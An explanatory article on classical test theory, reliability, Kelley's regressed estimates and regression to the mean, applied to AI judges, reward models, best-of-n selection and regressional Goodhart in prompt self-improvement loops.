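# Classical test theory and regression to the mean in proxy optimization

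## Observed scores, true scores and reliability

Psychologists and examiners use the statistics of classical test theory to work out how much of the variation in test scores is real and how much is luck. The theory treats every score as the sum of a stable part and a random part. The English psychologist Charles Spearman laid its foundations in 1904 while studying intelligence, and AI researchers now apply the same formulas to the scores that one AI model gives to another's answers. A person who picks the option with the highest score on an imperfect measure, or proxy, will tend to pick one that was lucky, and so will get less than the score suggests. Writers on AI alignment call this shortfall regressional Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned that measures lose their value once people use them to guide decisions.

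Suppose a student sits four editions of a mathematics test, all equally hard and written to the same specification. She scores 68, 74, 71 and 67. Her mathematics has not changed in between, but one edition happened to cover a topic she had just revised, and before another she slept badly. If she could go on sitting fresh editions for ever, without learning or tiring, her average would settle at some figure, say 70. Psychometricians, the statisticians of testing, call that long-run average her true score (T). The mark she gets on a given day is her observed score (X), and the difference between the two is the error (E):

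X = T + E

Her errors on the four editions were −2, +4, +1 and −3. In practice nobody knows these errors, because nobody can observe her true score, T. In *Measurement Models*, Brennan (2021) calls the equation "deceptively simple" because both terms on the right are unobservable and the model is useless without added definitions and assumptions.

A true score is the average of a person's observed scores over many repeated measurements, so it includes any systematic bias in them. For this reason, Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, warn against confusing it with "Platonic Truth". A textbook chapter, *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, gives an example in which students report their ages after privately flipping a coin, adding a year for heads and subtracting one for tails. Every answer is wrong, but over many flips each student's average approaches the real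 age. If heads still added a year but tails changed nothing, the average would approach a value half a year too high, which would by definition be the true score.

The definition also leaves open what counts as a repetition. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, let the investigator decide, so one test can have several true scores. Suppose a student has a headache while writing an essay. The headache lowers T if a repetition means giving the same essay to another marker, but it is part of E if a repetition means writing a new essay on another day.

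### From one student to many

Across a whole group of students, the variance of the observed scores is

Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E) + 2Cov(T, E)

The last term is zero. Each person's errors average out to nothing over repetitions, so strong students have no higher expected error than weak ones, and T and E cannot be correlated. That leaves

Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, points out that the zero covariance between true scores and errors is true by construction. The theory also assumes that the error in one measurement is independent of the errors in others, and that assumption can fail.

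Reliability (ρ) is the share of the observed variance that belongs to true scores:

ρ = Var(T) / Var(X)

If a class's marks have a variance of 100, of which 80 is variance in true scores, ρ is 0.8. Var(T) cannot be observed directly, so Spearman used two measurements. Two tests are parallel if each person has the same true score on both, the error variances are equal, and the errors are independent. Then X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂, and the two sets of marks share only T, so their covariance is Var(T). Dividing this by the variance of either test gives their correlation, Var(T)/Var(X), which is ρ. An examiner can therefore find the reliability by correlating the two sets of marks, without knowing anyone's true score. Similar steps show that the correlation between X and T is √ρ.

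Giving the same test twice is a poor substitute for giving two parallel tests. The American psychologist Truman Kelley argued in 1923 that people remember their answers, including their mistakes, so the same errors recur and the two sets of scores agree too closely.

### Spearman's correction

In 1904, Spearman was interested in how measurement error affects correlations. The statistician Karl Pearson had been astonished to find that brothers resembled each other about equally in body and mind, with a correlation of roughly 0.5 for both kinds of trait. Spearman objected that independent measurements of a mental trait disagree, which must lower the observed correlation.

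The size of the drag follows from the model. Random errors in two measures have nothing to do with each other or with the true scores, so they leave the covariance between the measures untouched. They do inflate each measure's standard deviation, and a correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. The observed correlation is therefore the correlation between true scores times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, and the correction undoes this:

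corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the observed correlation is 0.4 and both reliabilities are 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Revelle and Condon report that the correction raised the correlation for mental resemblance between brothers from 0.52 to 0.81.

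Pearson complained angrily that Spearman's formula was "invented by himself, but given without proof", and noted that it could return correlations above 1. For example, an observed correlation of 0.6 between two measures that each have a reliability of 0.5 gives a corrected correlation of 1.2. Spearman blamed sampling error for such cases and advised setting the result to 1. He supplied a proof in 1907, and a better one in 1910 that relied on errors being independent. William Brown, another British psychologist, disputed that assumption, saying that real errors are not random. Spearman conceded that errors might be linked, for instance when someone is ill on the day of both tests, and replied that the investigator should then design a better experiment. His answer is fair, but it means that the formula still depends on investigators collecting data with independent errors.

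Measurement error also limits how strongly a measure can correlate with anything else. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of AI models as judges of occupational work, estimated the reliability of its human ratings, averaged by occupation, at 0.093. If the classical assumptions hold, even a perfect measure of the underlying quality would correlate with those averages at no more than about √0.093, or 0.30. A judge with a correlation of 0.25 might therefore look poor even though it is close to that maximum. The paper offers the figure as context rather than a hard ceiling because the reliability estimate is itself uncertain.

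### Averaging several measurements

The obvious cure for noise is to measure again. If k parallel measurements have independent errors, their average has the same true-score variance as before and only 1/k of the error variance. Writing this in terms of the reliability ρ of one measurement gives the formula that Spearman and Brown published in adjacent articles in 1910:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

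Four measurements with ρ = 0.5 give 2/2.5, or 0.8. Going from four to sixteen raises that only to 0.94.

The formula assumes independent errors, but the errors of AI judges are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled about a thousand items, and the mean correlation between their errors was 0.391. A panel of k judges whose errors have correlation r is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges, in this case 2.18. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, which made them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than five. Independence is hard to get by mixing models, since shared errors persisted across model families,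 prompt styles and training seeds.

Shared errors also inflate reliability estimates, because they make judges agree and the Spearman-Brown formula calculates reliability from agreement. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies the formula to five judges from different companies and sensibly presents the result as an upper-bound estimate.

### Reliable scores of the wrong thing

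Validity is the psychometrician's word for whether a score measures what its users take it to measure. A common mistake among judges is a problem of validity, and reliability cannot detect it. Write V for the quality one cares about and B for a bias that recurs at every measurement, such as a marker's weakness for long answers. The average over repetitions is then

T = V + B

and the bias sits inside the true score. If B is the same for everyone, it shifts all the scores and leaves ρ alone. If it differs from answer to answer, and is unrelated to V, it adds to Var(T) and pushes ρ up. Lee and Harris draw the same consequence: bias can diminish validity without affecting reliability, and whoever includes its variance in a reliability coefficient should count it as true-score variance. A mathematics test with wordy questions may rank pupils very consistently, partly by how well they read.

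Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, had seven AI models rate texts and images under slightly altered prompts, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They then fitted a statistical model that estimates a hidden quality for each sample. They defined reliability as the variance of those estimates across samples, divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. On images, reliability was high, between 0.80 and 0.96, but the correlation between the models' ratings and human ratings was close to zero. The models were apparently consistent in measuring something other than what people saw in the pictures. On text, the correlations with human ratings ran from 0.2 to 0.5.

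### Reliability depends on who, or what, takes the test

Because ρ is a ratio of variances, it depends on the group taking the test as well as on the test itself. Suppose an exam's errors have a variance of 25. In a school whose pupils' true scores have a variance of 100, ρ is 100/125, or 0.8. If only the top set takes the exam, and their true scores have a variance of 25, the error variance is still 25 but ρ is 25/50, or 0.5. Anyone who uses ρ to estimate a true score from an observed one therefore needs the value for the relevant group.

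When an AI model does the marking, the reliability of its scores depends on which answers it marks, just as a test's reliability depends on which pupils take it. This is easy to forget. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested how much it matters. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-point checklist, so that the right verdict on every point was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then judged each point as present or absent. It returned usable verdicts on 180 answers and was wrong on 4.72% of the points.

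From these verdicts Zhu computed KR-20, a coefficient that George Frederic Kuder and Marion Richardson published in 1937 to estimate reliability from a single sitting. For K items, with p the share of answers that pass a given item, it is

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) / Var(X))

where the sum runs over the items and X is an answer's total. If passing one item says nothing about passing another, the variance of the totals is just the sum of the item variances, and KR-20 is zero. If good answers pass most items and bad ones fail most, the totals spread out and the coefficient rises.

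KR-20 was 0.522 on the judge's verdicts and 0.523 on the known correct verdicts, which contain no judging error. A team that took 0.52 as a sign of a mediocre judge would therefore have rated a perfect judge mediocre too. Zhu acknowledges that the near-tie was partly a coincidence. Errors scattered independently at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.470, but the actual errors clustered within answers and questions, which raised it again. With usable answers to only 13 questions, the data also cannot rule out a real difference of 0.05.

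The simulations make the stronger case. Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality.

| Range of answer quality (expected share of checklist points present) | Mean KR-20 |
|---|---|
| All answers at 50% | 0.007 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.098 |
| 30% to 70% | 0.317 |
| 20% to 80% | 0.522 |
| 10% to 90% | 0.679 |

Changing only the set of answers, with the same judge, raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. The judge's accuracy mattered much less at realistic error rates. On the widest set of answers, going from a perfect judge to one that errs 5% of the time lowered the coefficient by only 0.04. A judge wrong on 20% of points could match one wrong on 10%, at about 0.45, if the answers it scored were more varied.

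Choi and colleagues took 0.7 as the conventional minimum for reliability and wrote that a model with low reliability "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that their coefficient, like KR-20, depends on the variance of the samples, even though it comes from a different statistical model.

Their own results support the objection. When the seven models rated whether dialogues were understandable, all seven fell below the threshold, with reliabilities of 0.34 to 0.53. When they rated the coherence of dialogues from the same benchmark, all seven scored between 0.79 and 0.86. Nearly all the dialogues were probably understandable, which left little variance to detect, since seven models from four families are unlikely to share an inability that affects one question and not the other. The understandability scale had only two points, but so did the groundedness scale, where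 reliability was 0.70 to 0.73. The rating scale also affects reliability. OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 0.57 to 0.95 on naturalness when the scale grew from three points to five.

Comparisons of reliability between judges are more trustworthy when the judges score the same material. For the helpfulness of one set of responses, reliability ranged from 0.64 for Llama-4-Maverick to 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the choice of responses cannot explain that gap. But a higher coefficient does not necessarily mean a more accurate judge, because clustered errors can raise it.

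Running one judge twice on the same prompt does not help either. In an earlier pilot of Zhu's with 20 answers, the second run returned identical scores, giving a coefficient of 1.000 that would have been the same however bad the judge was. Kelley objected to repeated tests for a similar reason, because pupils remember the first test. Zhu argues that learning about the judge requires either correct verdicts to check it against or deliberate variation in its instructions. Checked against the correct verdicts, Claude Haiku 4.5 was lenient. It gave credit for 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and overlooked only 0.1% of those present.

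## Kelley's formula and regression to the mean

A pupil who scores 130 on an imperfect test, in a group that averages 100, probably has a true score below 130. The English scientist Francis Galton first noticed this kind of effect in seeds. Large seeds had offspring that were smaller than themselves on average, and very small seeds had larger ones. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), he looked for the effect in people by comparing the heights of 930 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's, then averaged each couple's heights to get a "mid-parent" height. When the mid-parent height was 3 inches above the population average of 68¼ inches, the children averaged only 2 inches above it, and the children of short parents were closer to the average in the same proportion.

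Whenever two quantities are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, calls this "a point not about genetics but about statistics". Galton explained the effect in children's heights by ancestry. He argued that children inherit partly from more distant ancestors, whose average height is that of the population, and that this dilutes the parents' contribution. But he also noticed that men 3 inches above average had mid-parents only 1 inch above it, which ancestry cannot explain because children do not pass height to their parents.

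The two fractions, two-thirds and one-third, come from the same calculation. The slope of the best straight line for predicting one quantity from another is their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. The covariance is the same in both directions, but a mid-parent's height is the average of two people's heights, so it has about half the variance of a single person's. Predicting from the mid-parent's height therefore gives a slope about twice as steep as predicting in the other direction.

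### Deriving the formula

The same calculation predicts a true score from an observed one. Errors average zero across the group, so T and X have the same mean. Suppose a straight line through that mean predicts that someone whose observed score is x points above it has a true score bx points above it. The average squared error of these predictions is

Var(T) − 2b Cov(T, X) + b² Var(X)

which is smallest when b = Cov(T, X)/Var(X). Since X = T + E, and T and E are uncorrelated, Cov(T, X) is just Var(T). The slope is therefore

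b = Var(T)/Var(X) = ρ

and adding the group mean back in gives Kelley's formula:

regressed estimate = ρX + (1 − ρ) × group mean

*Regression To The Mean Fallacies*, an online essay, traces the argument to Kelley's *Statistical Method* (1923) and *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927). Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, cites the version in Kelley's *Fundamentals of Statistics* (1947). Each person's estimated true score equals their observed score when the reliability ρ is 1, and equals the group mean when ρ is 0, because the test then carries no information.

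On a test with a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.8, a pupil who scores 130 has a regressed estimate of 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 100 = 124. The formula attributes 24 of her 30 points above the mean to her true score and the other 6 to luck.

This example involves two standard errors that are easy to confuse. The variance of the observed scores is 15², or 225, of which 180 is true-score variance and 45 is error variance. The standard error of measurement is √45, or about 6.7, and describes how one person's observed scores would scatter around her true score if she took the test repeatedly. The standard error of estimation is √(225 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 6, and describes how the true scores of everyone who scored 130 scatter around 124. If true scores and errors are both normally distributed, about two-thirds of those people have true scores between 118 and 130, and about one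 in six has a true score above 130.

### Why the retest score is also 124

If the pupil takes a parallel test, her expected score is again 124. Her true score has not changed, and her new error is independent of the old one, so it averages zero. The slope for predicting one parallel test from the other gives the same answer, since it equals their correlation, ρ, when the two tests have equal variances. A single retest score is harder to predict than her true score because it includes new error. Its standard deviation around 124 is √(36 + 45), or 9.

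Regression to the mean also appears when the tests are compared in reverse order. People who score 130 on the second test averaged 124 on the first, and a later test can't affect an earlier score. The regression therefore doesn't mean that something pushes high scorers' results down. The group's scores are as spread out on the second test as on the first, because as the top scorers fall back, others have a lucky day and take their places.

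Senn simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 people on two occasions, with no treatment in between. The average was close to 90 mmHg both times, and the correlation between the two readings was just under 0.8. On the first occasion, 285 people had readings above 95, a common threshold for high blood pressure. Their average was more than 2 mmHg lower on the second occasion. A doctor who had followed up only those 285 would have seen an improvement and missed the people whose readings had risen past 95.

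Senn thinks regression to the mean explains much of what doctors credit to placebos, since patients usually need an extreme reading to enter a trial. Separating regression from a placebo effect requires a third group of patients who get neither the treatment nor a placebo, because their readings would regress too. Few trials have included such a group, and according to Senn, those trials give reliable evidence of a placebo effect only for pain.

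### Unbiased for each person, too high for the top scorers

By definition, each person's observed scores average out to her true score, so the test is unbiased for each person. But the people who scored 130 have true scores that average 124, so their observed scores are 6 points too high on average.

Both statements are true because the first averages over the scores one person might get, while the second averages over the people who might have got a given score. Someone with a true score of 124 can score 130 with an error of +6, and someone with a true score of 136 can do so with an error of −6. The two errors are equally likely. But in a normally distributed group, true scores near 124 are about seven times as common as true scores near 136, so most people who score 130 have a positive error.

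Brennan states that errors average zero in any subgroup of examinees, provided the subgroup was not selected by observed score. The average error is zero among left-handed pupils and among pupils with true scores above 120, but not among pupils with observed scores above 120.

Selecting on X also breaks the assumption that true scores and errors are uncorrelated. Among people who scored 130, anyone with a true score of 120 had an error of +10, and anyone with a true score of 135 had an error of −5. Within that subgroup, the correlation between T and E is −1.

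### Are regressed estimates better?

Brennan objects to treating regressed estimates as part of classical test theory, partly because they are biased for individuals. Over many tests, a pupil whose true score is 130 will have observed scores that average 130 but regressed estimates that average 124. The estimates are too low for strong pupils and too high for weak ones, so their errors are correlated with true scores, and the usual formulas no longer apply. In the example, the regressed estimates have a variance of 0.8² × 225, or 144. Dividing the true-score variance of 180 by this gives an impossible "reliability" of 1.25.

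The usual defence of regressed estimates is that they are more accurate. Their average squared error is 36, against 45 for the observed scores. Rasmusen (2021) explains that shrinking an estimate biases it but always reduces its variance, and can thereby reduce its mean squared error. Brennan grants that 36 is smaller but doubts that the comparison means much, because the 45 measures errors of measurement and the 36 measures errors of prediction. That distinction matters to a theorist, but someone who has to act on a guess about a true score will mostly care how far off the guess is likely to be.

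Not everyone gains, though. For a pupil whose true score is d points from the mean, the mean squared error of the regressed estimate is

(0.2d)² + 0.8² × 45 = 0.04d² + 28.8

where the first term is the squared bias and the second is what remains of the error variance after shrinking. This is below 45 for anyone within about 20 points of the mean, or some 87% of a normally distributed group. For a pupil with a true score of 130 it is 64.8, so the formula serves her worse than her raw marks would.

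Brennan's complaint therefore applies most strongly to exceptional people, but nobody can identify them from a score of 130. For someone who knows only the observed score, 124 is the right estimate on average, and 130 is too high.

### Which group?

Kelley's formula can be read as a Bayesian update of a belief about the pupil's true score. Lewis sets this out for normally distributed scores in *An Introduction to Classical Test Theory and Reliability*. Before the test, we know only that the pupil belongs to the group, so the prior belief is the group's distribution of true scores, with a mean of 100 and a variance of 180. The pupil then scores 130 on the test, which has an error variance of 45. The updated belief has a mean of 124 and a standard deviation of 6, as before.

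The mean of the updated belief is a weighted average of the score and the group mean. For estimates of this kind, *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model* (Lindley and Smith, 1972) gives weights that are inversely proportional to the variances. Here 1/45 is four times 1/180, so the score gets a weight of 0.8 and the group mean gets 0.2.

On this reading, the estimate has to depend on the group, and a person belongs to many groups. If the pupil attends a school where the mean is 110 and the reliability is also 0.8, her regressed estimate is 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 110 = 126. Brennan considers it a drawback of the method that an examinee has as many regressed estimates as she has groups.

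The two estimates are consistent because they describe different groups. The average true score is 124 among all the pupils who scored 130, and 126 among those at her school. The school figure predicts her next result better because it uses more information about her. But it also means that two pupils with the same mark get different estimates if they come from different schools. On a retest, the pupils from the stronger school will do better on average, even without any teaching in between. Statisticians call this Kelley's paradox. An examiner might reasonably accept the prediction but refuse to put it on a certificate, which ought to depend on the pupil's own work.

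Reliability also depends on the group. If the school is selective, so that its true-score variance is only 90 while the error variance is still 45, ρ falls to 0.67 and the estimate becomes 123.3, which is lower than the national estimate even though the school's mean is higher.

Narrow groups also have few members, which makes their averages uncertain. In *Bayesian M-Group Regression*, Molenaar and Lewis survey a compromise for estimating prediction equations in several comparable groups. The statistician takes a weighted average of each group's separate estimate and the pooled estimate, with weights determined largely by the data. Molenaar and Lewis describe the method as an extension of Kelley's formula.

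### When shrinking changes the ranking

If everyone has the same group mean and the same reliability, Kelley's formula multiplies every observed score by the same positive number and adds the same constant. This changes neither the ranking nor the correlation with true scores. An employer therefore does not need the formula to find the highest-scoring applicant, but does need it to estimate how good that applicant is.

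The ranking can change when reliabilities differ. Suppose two applicants come from a group with a mean of 100. One scores 130 on a short test with a reliability of 0.5, and the other scores 124 on a longer test with a reliability of 0.9.

| Observed score | Reliability | Regressed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 100 = 115 |
| 124 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 124 + 0.1 × 100 = 121.6 |

The second applicant is the better bet, because the first one's higher score is weaker evidence.

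Different group means can also reverse the order of two scores. With a reliability of 0.8 in both groups, a score of 130 in a group that averages 100 gives an estimated true score of 124, while a score of 128 in a group that averages 110 gives 124.4. Brennan notes that regressing men's scores to the men's mean and women's to the women's would almost certainly change the ranking of the whole population.

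### The best straight line and the actual average

The derivation of Kelley's formula used only means, variances and the fact that T and E are uncorrelated. These are enough to find the best straight line for predicting T from X, but not to show that the average true score at each observed score lies on that line. Liu, Pek and Maydeu-Olivares (2024), in *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective*, define regression in terms of those averages, and the curve that joins them can have any shape.

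Suppose half of a group have true scores of 90 and the other half 110, and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The mean is 100 and the reliability is 0.5. For an observed score of 130, Kelley's formula gives 115, although nobody in the group has a true score above 110. Nearly everyone who scores 130 has a true score of 110, so their average true score is just under 110. For an observed score of 110, the formula gives 105, which is below the actual average of 107.6.

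When true scores and errors are independent and both normally distributed, the averages lie exactly on the line. Lewis assumes normality throughout and says that it never holds except in simulated data, but considers the resulting formulas useful in many settings. An example from Liu and colleagues suggests that the departure from a straight line can be mild. They model a test of three right-or-wrong questions, with a hidden ability that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Combining their figures for the different patterns of answers gives average abilities of about −0.96, −0.34, 0.37 and 1.22 for people with none, one, two and three right. The steps grow from 0.62 to 0.85, so the relationship is curved, but a straight line would not be far off.

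The danger is greater at the extremes. The line's position depends mostly on the many people near the middle of the group, so it can predict well overall but be badly wrong for the few with the highest scores.

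## Why the highest proxy score overstates true value

The pupils who scored 130 had true scores that averaged 124. Similarly, an employer who hires the applicant with the top score will usually get someone less able than the score suggests. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this effect regressional Goodhart in 2017. He defined it as the effect where selecting for a proxy selects for both the true goal and the difference between the proxy and the goal.

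*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four types of Goodhart's law. In the first, regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus normally distributed noise. This is the classical test theory equation X = T + E, with X as the proxy, T as the goal and E as the noise. The other three types are extremal Goodhart, in which extreme proxy scores come from conditions where the usual relationship between proxy and goal fails; causal Goodhart, in which acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal; and adversarial Goodhart, in which agents with other goals exploit the proxy. Although the two fields share this mathematics, none of the paper's seven references is a work of psychometrics, and there is no documented evidence that one field took it from the other.

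Classical test theory and proxy selection also define error differently. A reward model is an AI model that developers train to predict which answers people prefer. If it always gives the same answer the same score, its scores contain no error in the test theory sense, and any recurring bias is part of the true score. In proxy selection, T is the value one wants, so that bias is part of E, which varies across candidates rather than across repetitions.

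Estimating ρ therefore requires a sample of answers whose true value is known. T and E may also be correlated, although classical test theory defines them as uncorrelated. For example, if a reward model scores long answers higher and better answers tend to be longer, its error rises with true value.

### The best of n candidates

In best-of-n, an AI model writes n answers to a question, and someone keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Assume that the answers are independent, and that T and E are normally distributed and independent of each other.

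Let κ(n) be the expected largest of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.03 for n = 4 and 1.77 for n = 16. Proxy scores have a standard deviation of σ(X), so the highest of n scores is on average σ(X)κ(n) above the mean.

For normal T and E, Kelley's formula then puts the winner's expected true value ρ times as far above the mean. Knowing that the answer won changes nothing, because the other answers' scores carry no information about its true value. Therefore:

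expected proxy score above the mean = σ(X)κ(n)

expected true gain over the mean = ρσ(X)κ(n)

expected overstatement = (1 − ρ)σ(X)κ(n)

If T and E both have a standard deviation of 1, X has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, and ρ is 0.5. Averaging four independent scores for each answer cuts the error variance to 0.25 and raises ρ to 0.8.

| Candidates | Scorings per candidate | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | Overstatement |
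|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.98 | 1.58 | 0.40 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 4 to 16 raises the winner's true value from 0.73 to 1.25, but it also increases the overstatement. With 16 candidates, averaging four scorings of each raises the winner's true value further, to 1.58, but lowers its proxy score from 2.50 to 1.98. Someone who compared single and averaged scoring by the winners' proxy scores would therefore choose single scoring, even though it selects a worse candidate on average.

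### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts had already described this effect. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their simplest example, in which three options are all truly worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is κ(3), and all of it is overstatement because ρ is 0.

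The optimizer's curse weakens as the options become easier to tell apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, report an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the three true values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. The original article reported 0.22 and 0.00 because of a simulation error, so the curse persists over wider gaps than that article suggested.

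They propose combining each estimate with a prior belief about the options before choosing. When values and errors are normally distributed, this gives Kelley's regressed estimate. In the example, the winner of 16 has a proxy score of 2.50 and a regressed estimate of 1.25, which is right on average.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) treat regressional Goodhart and the optimizer's curse as the same thing. They argue that the Bayesian remedy is often infeasible to calculate, and that its result is trustworthy only if the prior describes the world well. For Kelley's formula, this condition on the prior means knowing the mean and the reliability for the candidates in question.

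Using the regressed estimate corrects the expectation but does not lead to a better choice of answer, at least when every candidate has the same mean and reliability. The best of 16 answers has an expected true value of 1.77, while the one with the highest proxy score has 1.25. The difference of 0.52 is the expected loss from choosing with a noisy score.

### Is it really Goodhart's law?

Garrabrant considers regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of his four types. He advises continuing to choose the option with the highest proxy score, because its expected true value is still the highest. This is correct for normal errors, but Demski and Garrabrant describe an exception. Suppose true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is either +10 or −10 with equal probability. An option that scores 9 almost certainly has a true value of −1, while one that scores −9 almost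 certainly has a true value of 1, so the option with the lower score is better.

Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart the most fundamental type and write that "it cannot be avoided". No one can choose perfectly with an imperfect score, but the effect can still be called benign because someone who knows ρ can avoid being disappointed on average.

The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to using Goodhart's name for the regressional case. Goodhart originally claimed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control, and the post points out that nothing collapses here. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, but if seven-foot players are still better on average than shorter ones, it is as good a guide as it ever was. The critic would reserve the term for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes inevitable.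 Manheim replied that his later work, including the 2018 paper, had conceded or addressed many of the points.

As the critic notes, correlations usually shrink when the range of scores narrows. In the example with standard deviations of 1, the correlation between X and T is 0.71 among all candidates but only about 0.38 among the top tenth by proxy score. The top candidates' scores are close together, so it is hard to tell from them which candidate is best. But an extra point of X still predicts an extra half point of T, even among the top candidates.

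The critic seems to be right about the term "Goodhart effect". Manheim and Garrabrant define it as a collapse of the relationship between proxy and goal, but in their simple model the line that predicts T from X stays the same however hard one selects. Whatever the effect is called, the winner's score still overstates its true value, which matters to anyone who reports that score as an achievement.

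### Choosing between answers to one prompt

Best-of-n depends on the proxy's reliability among the candidates for a single prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that a broader reliability figure can be very misleading. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare AI models, with four answers to each from Meta's Llama models. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference labels that came with the data.

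The correlation between scores and labels was 0.47 across all the answers, but only 0.27 within prompts. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and a judge can notice this without being able to tell which answer is best. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the labels and 74% in the judge's scores.

Landesberg then found that choosing the answer with the judge's highest score captured 21.0% of the possible gain. The possible gain is the difference in label between the best of the four answers and a random one.

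The normal model predicts this share, although Landesberg does not make the comparison. A perfect chooser would gain σ(T)κ(n), and someone using the proxy gains ρσ(X)κ(n). Since σ(T) is √ρ times σ(X), the share captured is √ρ, the correlation between X and T, regardless of the number of candidates. For GPT-5 the model predicts 27%, somewhat above the actual 21%. One likely reason is that the model assumes continuous scores, whereas GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs of answers tied.

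Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 of the prompts, and the prediction does well there too.

| Judge | Within-prompt correlation (predicted share) | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 18.6% |

These five predictions are all within six percentage points, but others are far off. On 300 prompts from the benchmark RewardBench 2, the correlation was 0.63 but the judge captured 86.7% of the possible gain, perhaps because true values there are far from normal. In a pilot with four answers from a single model to each of 24 prompts, the correlation was 0.29 but the judge captured only 2.2%. The pilot result could be chance with so few prompts, but it is worth testing on more because best-of-n is commonly used with several answers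 from one model.

Adding deliberately unhelpful answers to the main data raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share captured from 21.0% to 67.2%. The judge was the same, but the answers varied more, just as a more varied group of pupils makes a test look more reliable.

On 500 prompts, averaging five scorings of each answer raised the judge's accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Most of the judge's error apparently recurs each time, so averaging cannot remove it. Asking the judge to compare answers in pairs raised the share captured from 21.1% to 61.2% when there were only two answers to choose from. In a stricter test with four answers, however, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

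### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Some AI systems try to improve themselves by proposing a change, scoring it on a small set of tasks and keeping it if the score goes up. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied how far such scores exceed real performance, mostly using Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 models. In each of 20 rounds, a model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The system scored these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which stayed the same in every round, and kept the best version if it beat the current one. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

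Hu and Tang also scored the final instructions on 600 held-out items not used in the selection. In the main study, which they planned in advance, the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

To test the theory, they applied the same kind of shrinkage as Kelley's formula to each round, using the average of that round's candidates as the group mean. They split the 600 items in two, picked the best candidate on one part, and estimated its true lead over that average from the other part. With 16 items for selection, the winner's true lead was between 1% and 51% of its lead on the selection items, depending on the model and task. The normal model predicted these fractions with an average error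 of 0.064 across all the settings and set sizes. Replacing the normal distribution with the actual distribution of effects reduced the error to 0.034.

The system's rule of keeping only apparent improvements adds to the overstatement when most changes are harmful. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the new versions were truly better than the current one. If a change is truly harmful by one standard error of the measurement, it passes only when measurement error raises its score by more than that. Among the changes that pass, the error averages 1.53 standard errors, so a true loss of one standard error looks on average like a gain of about half a standard error.

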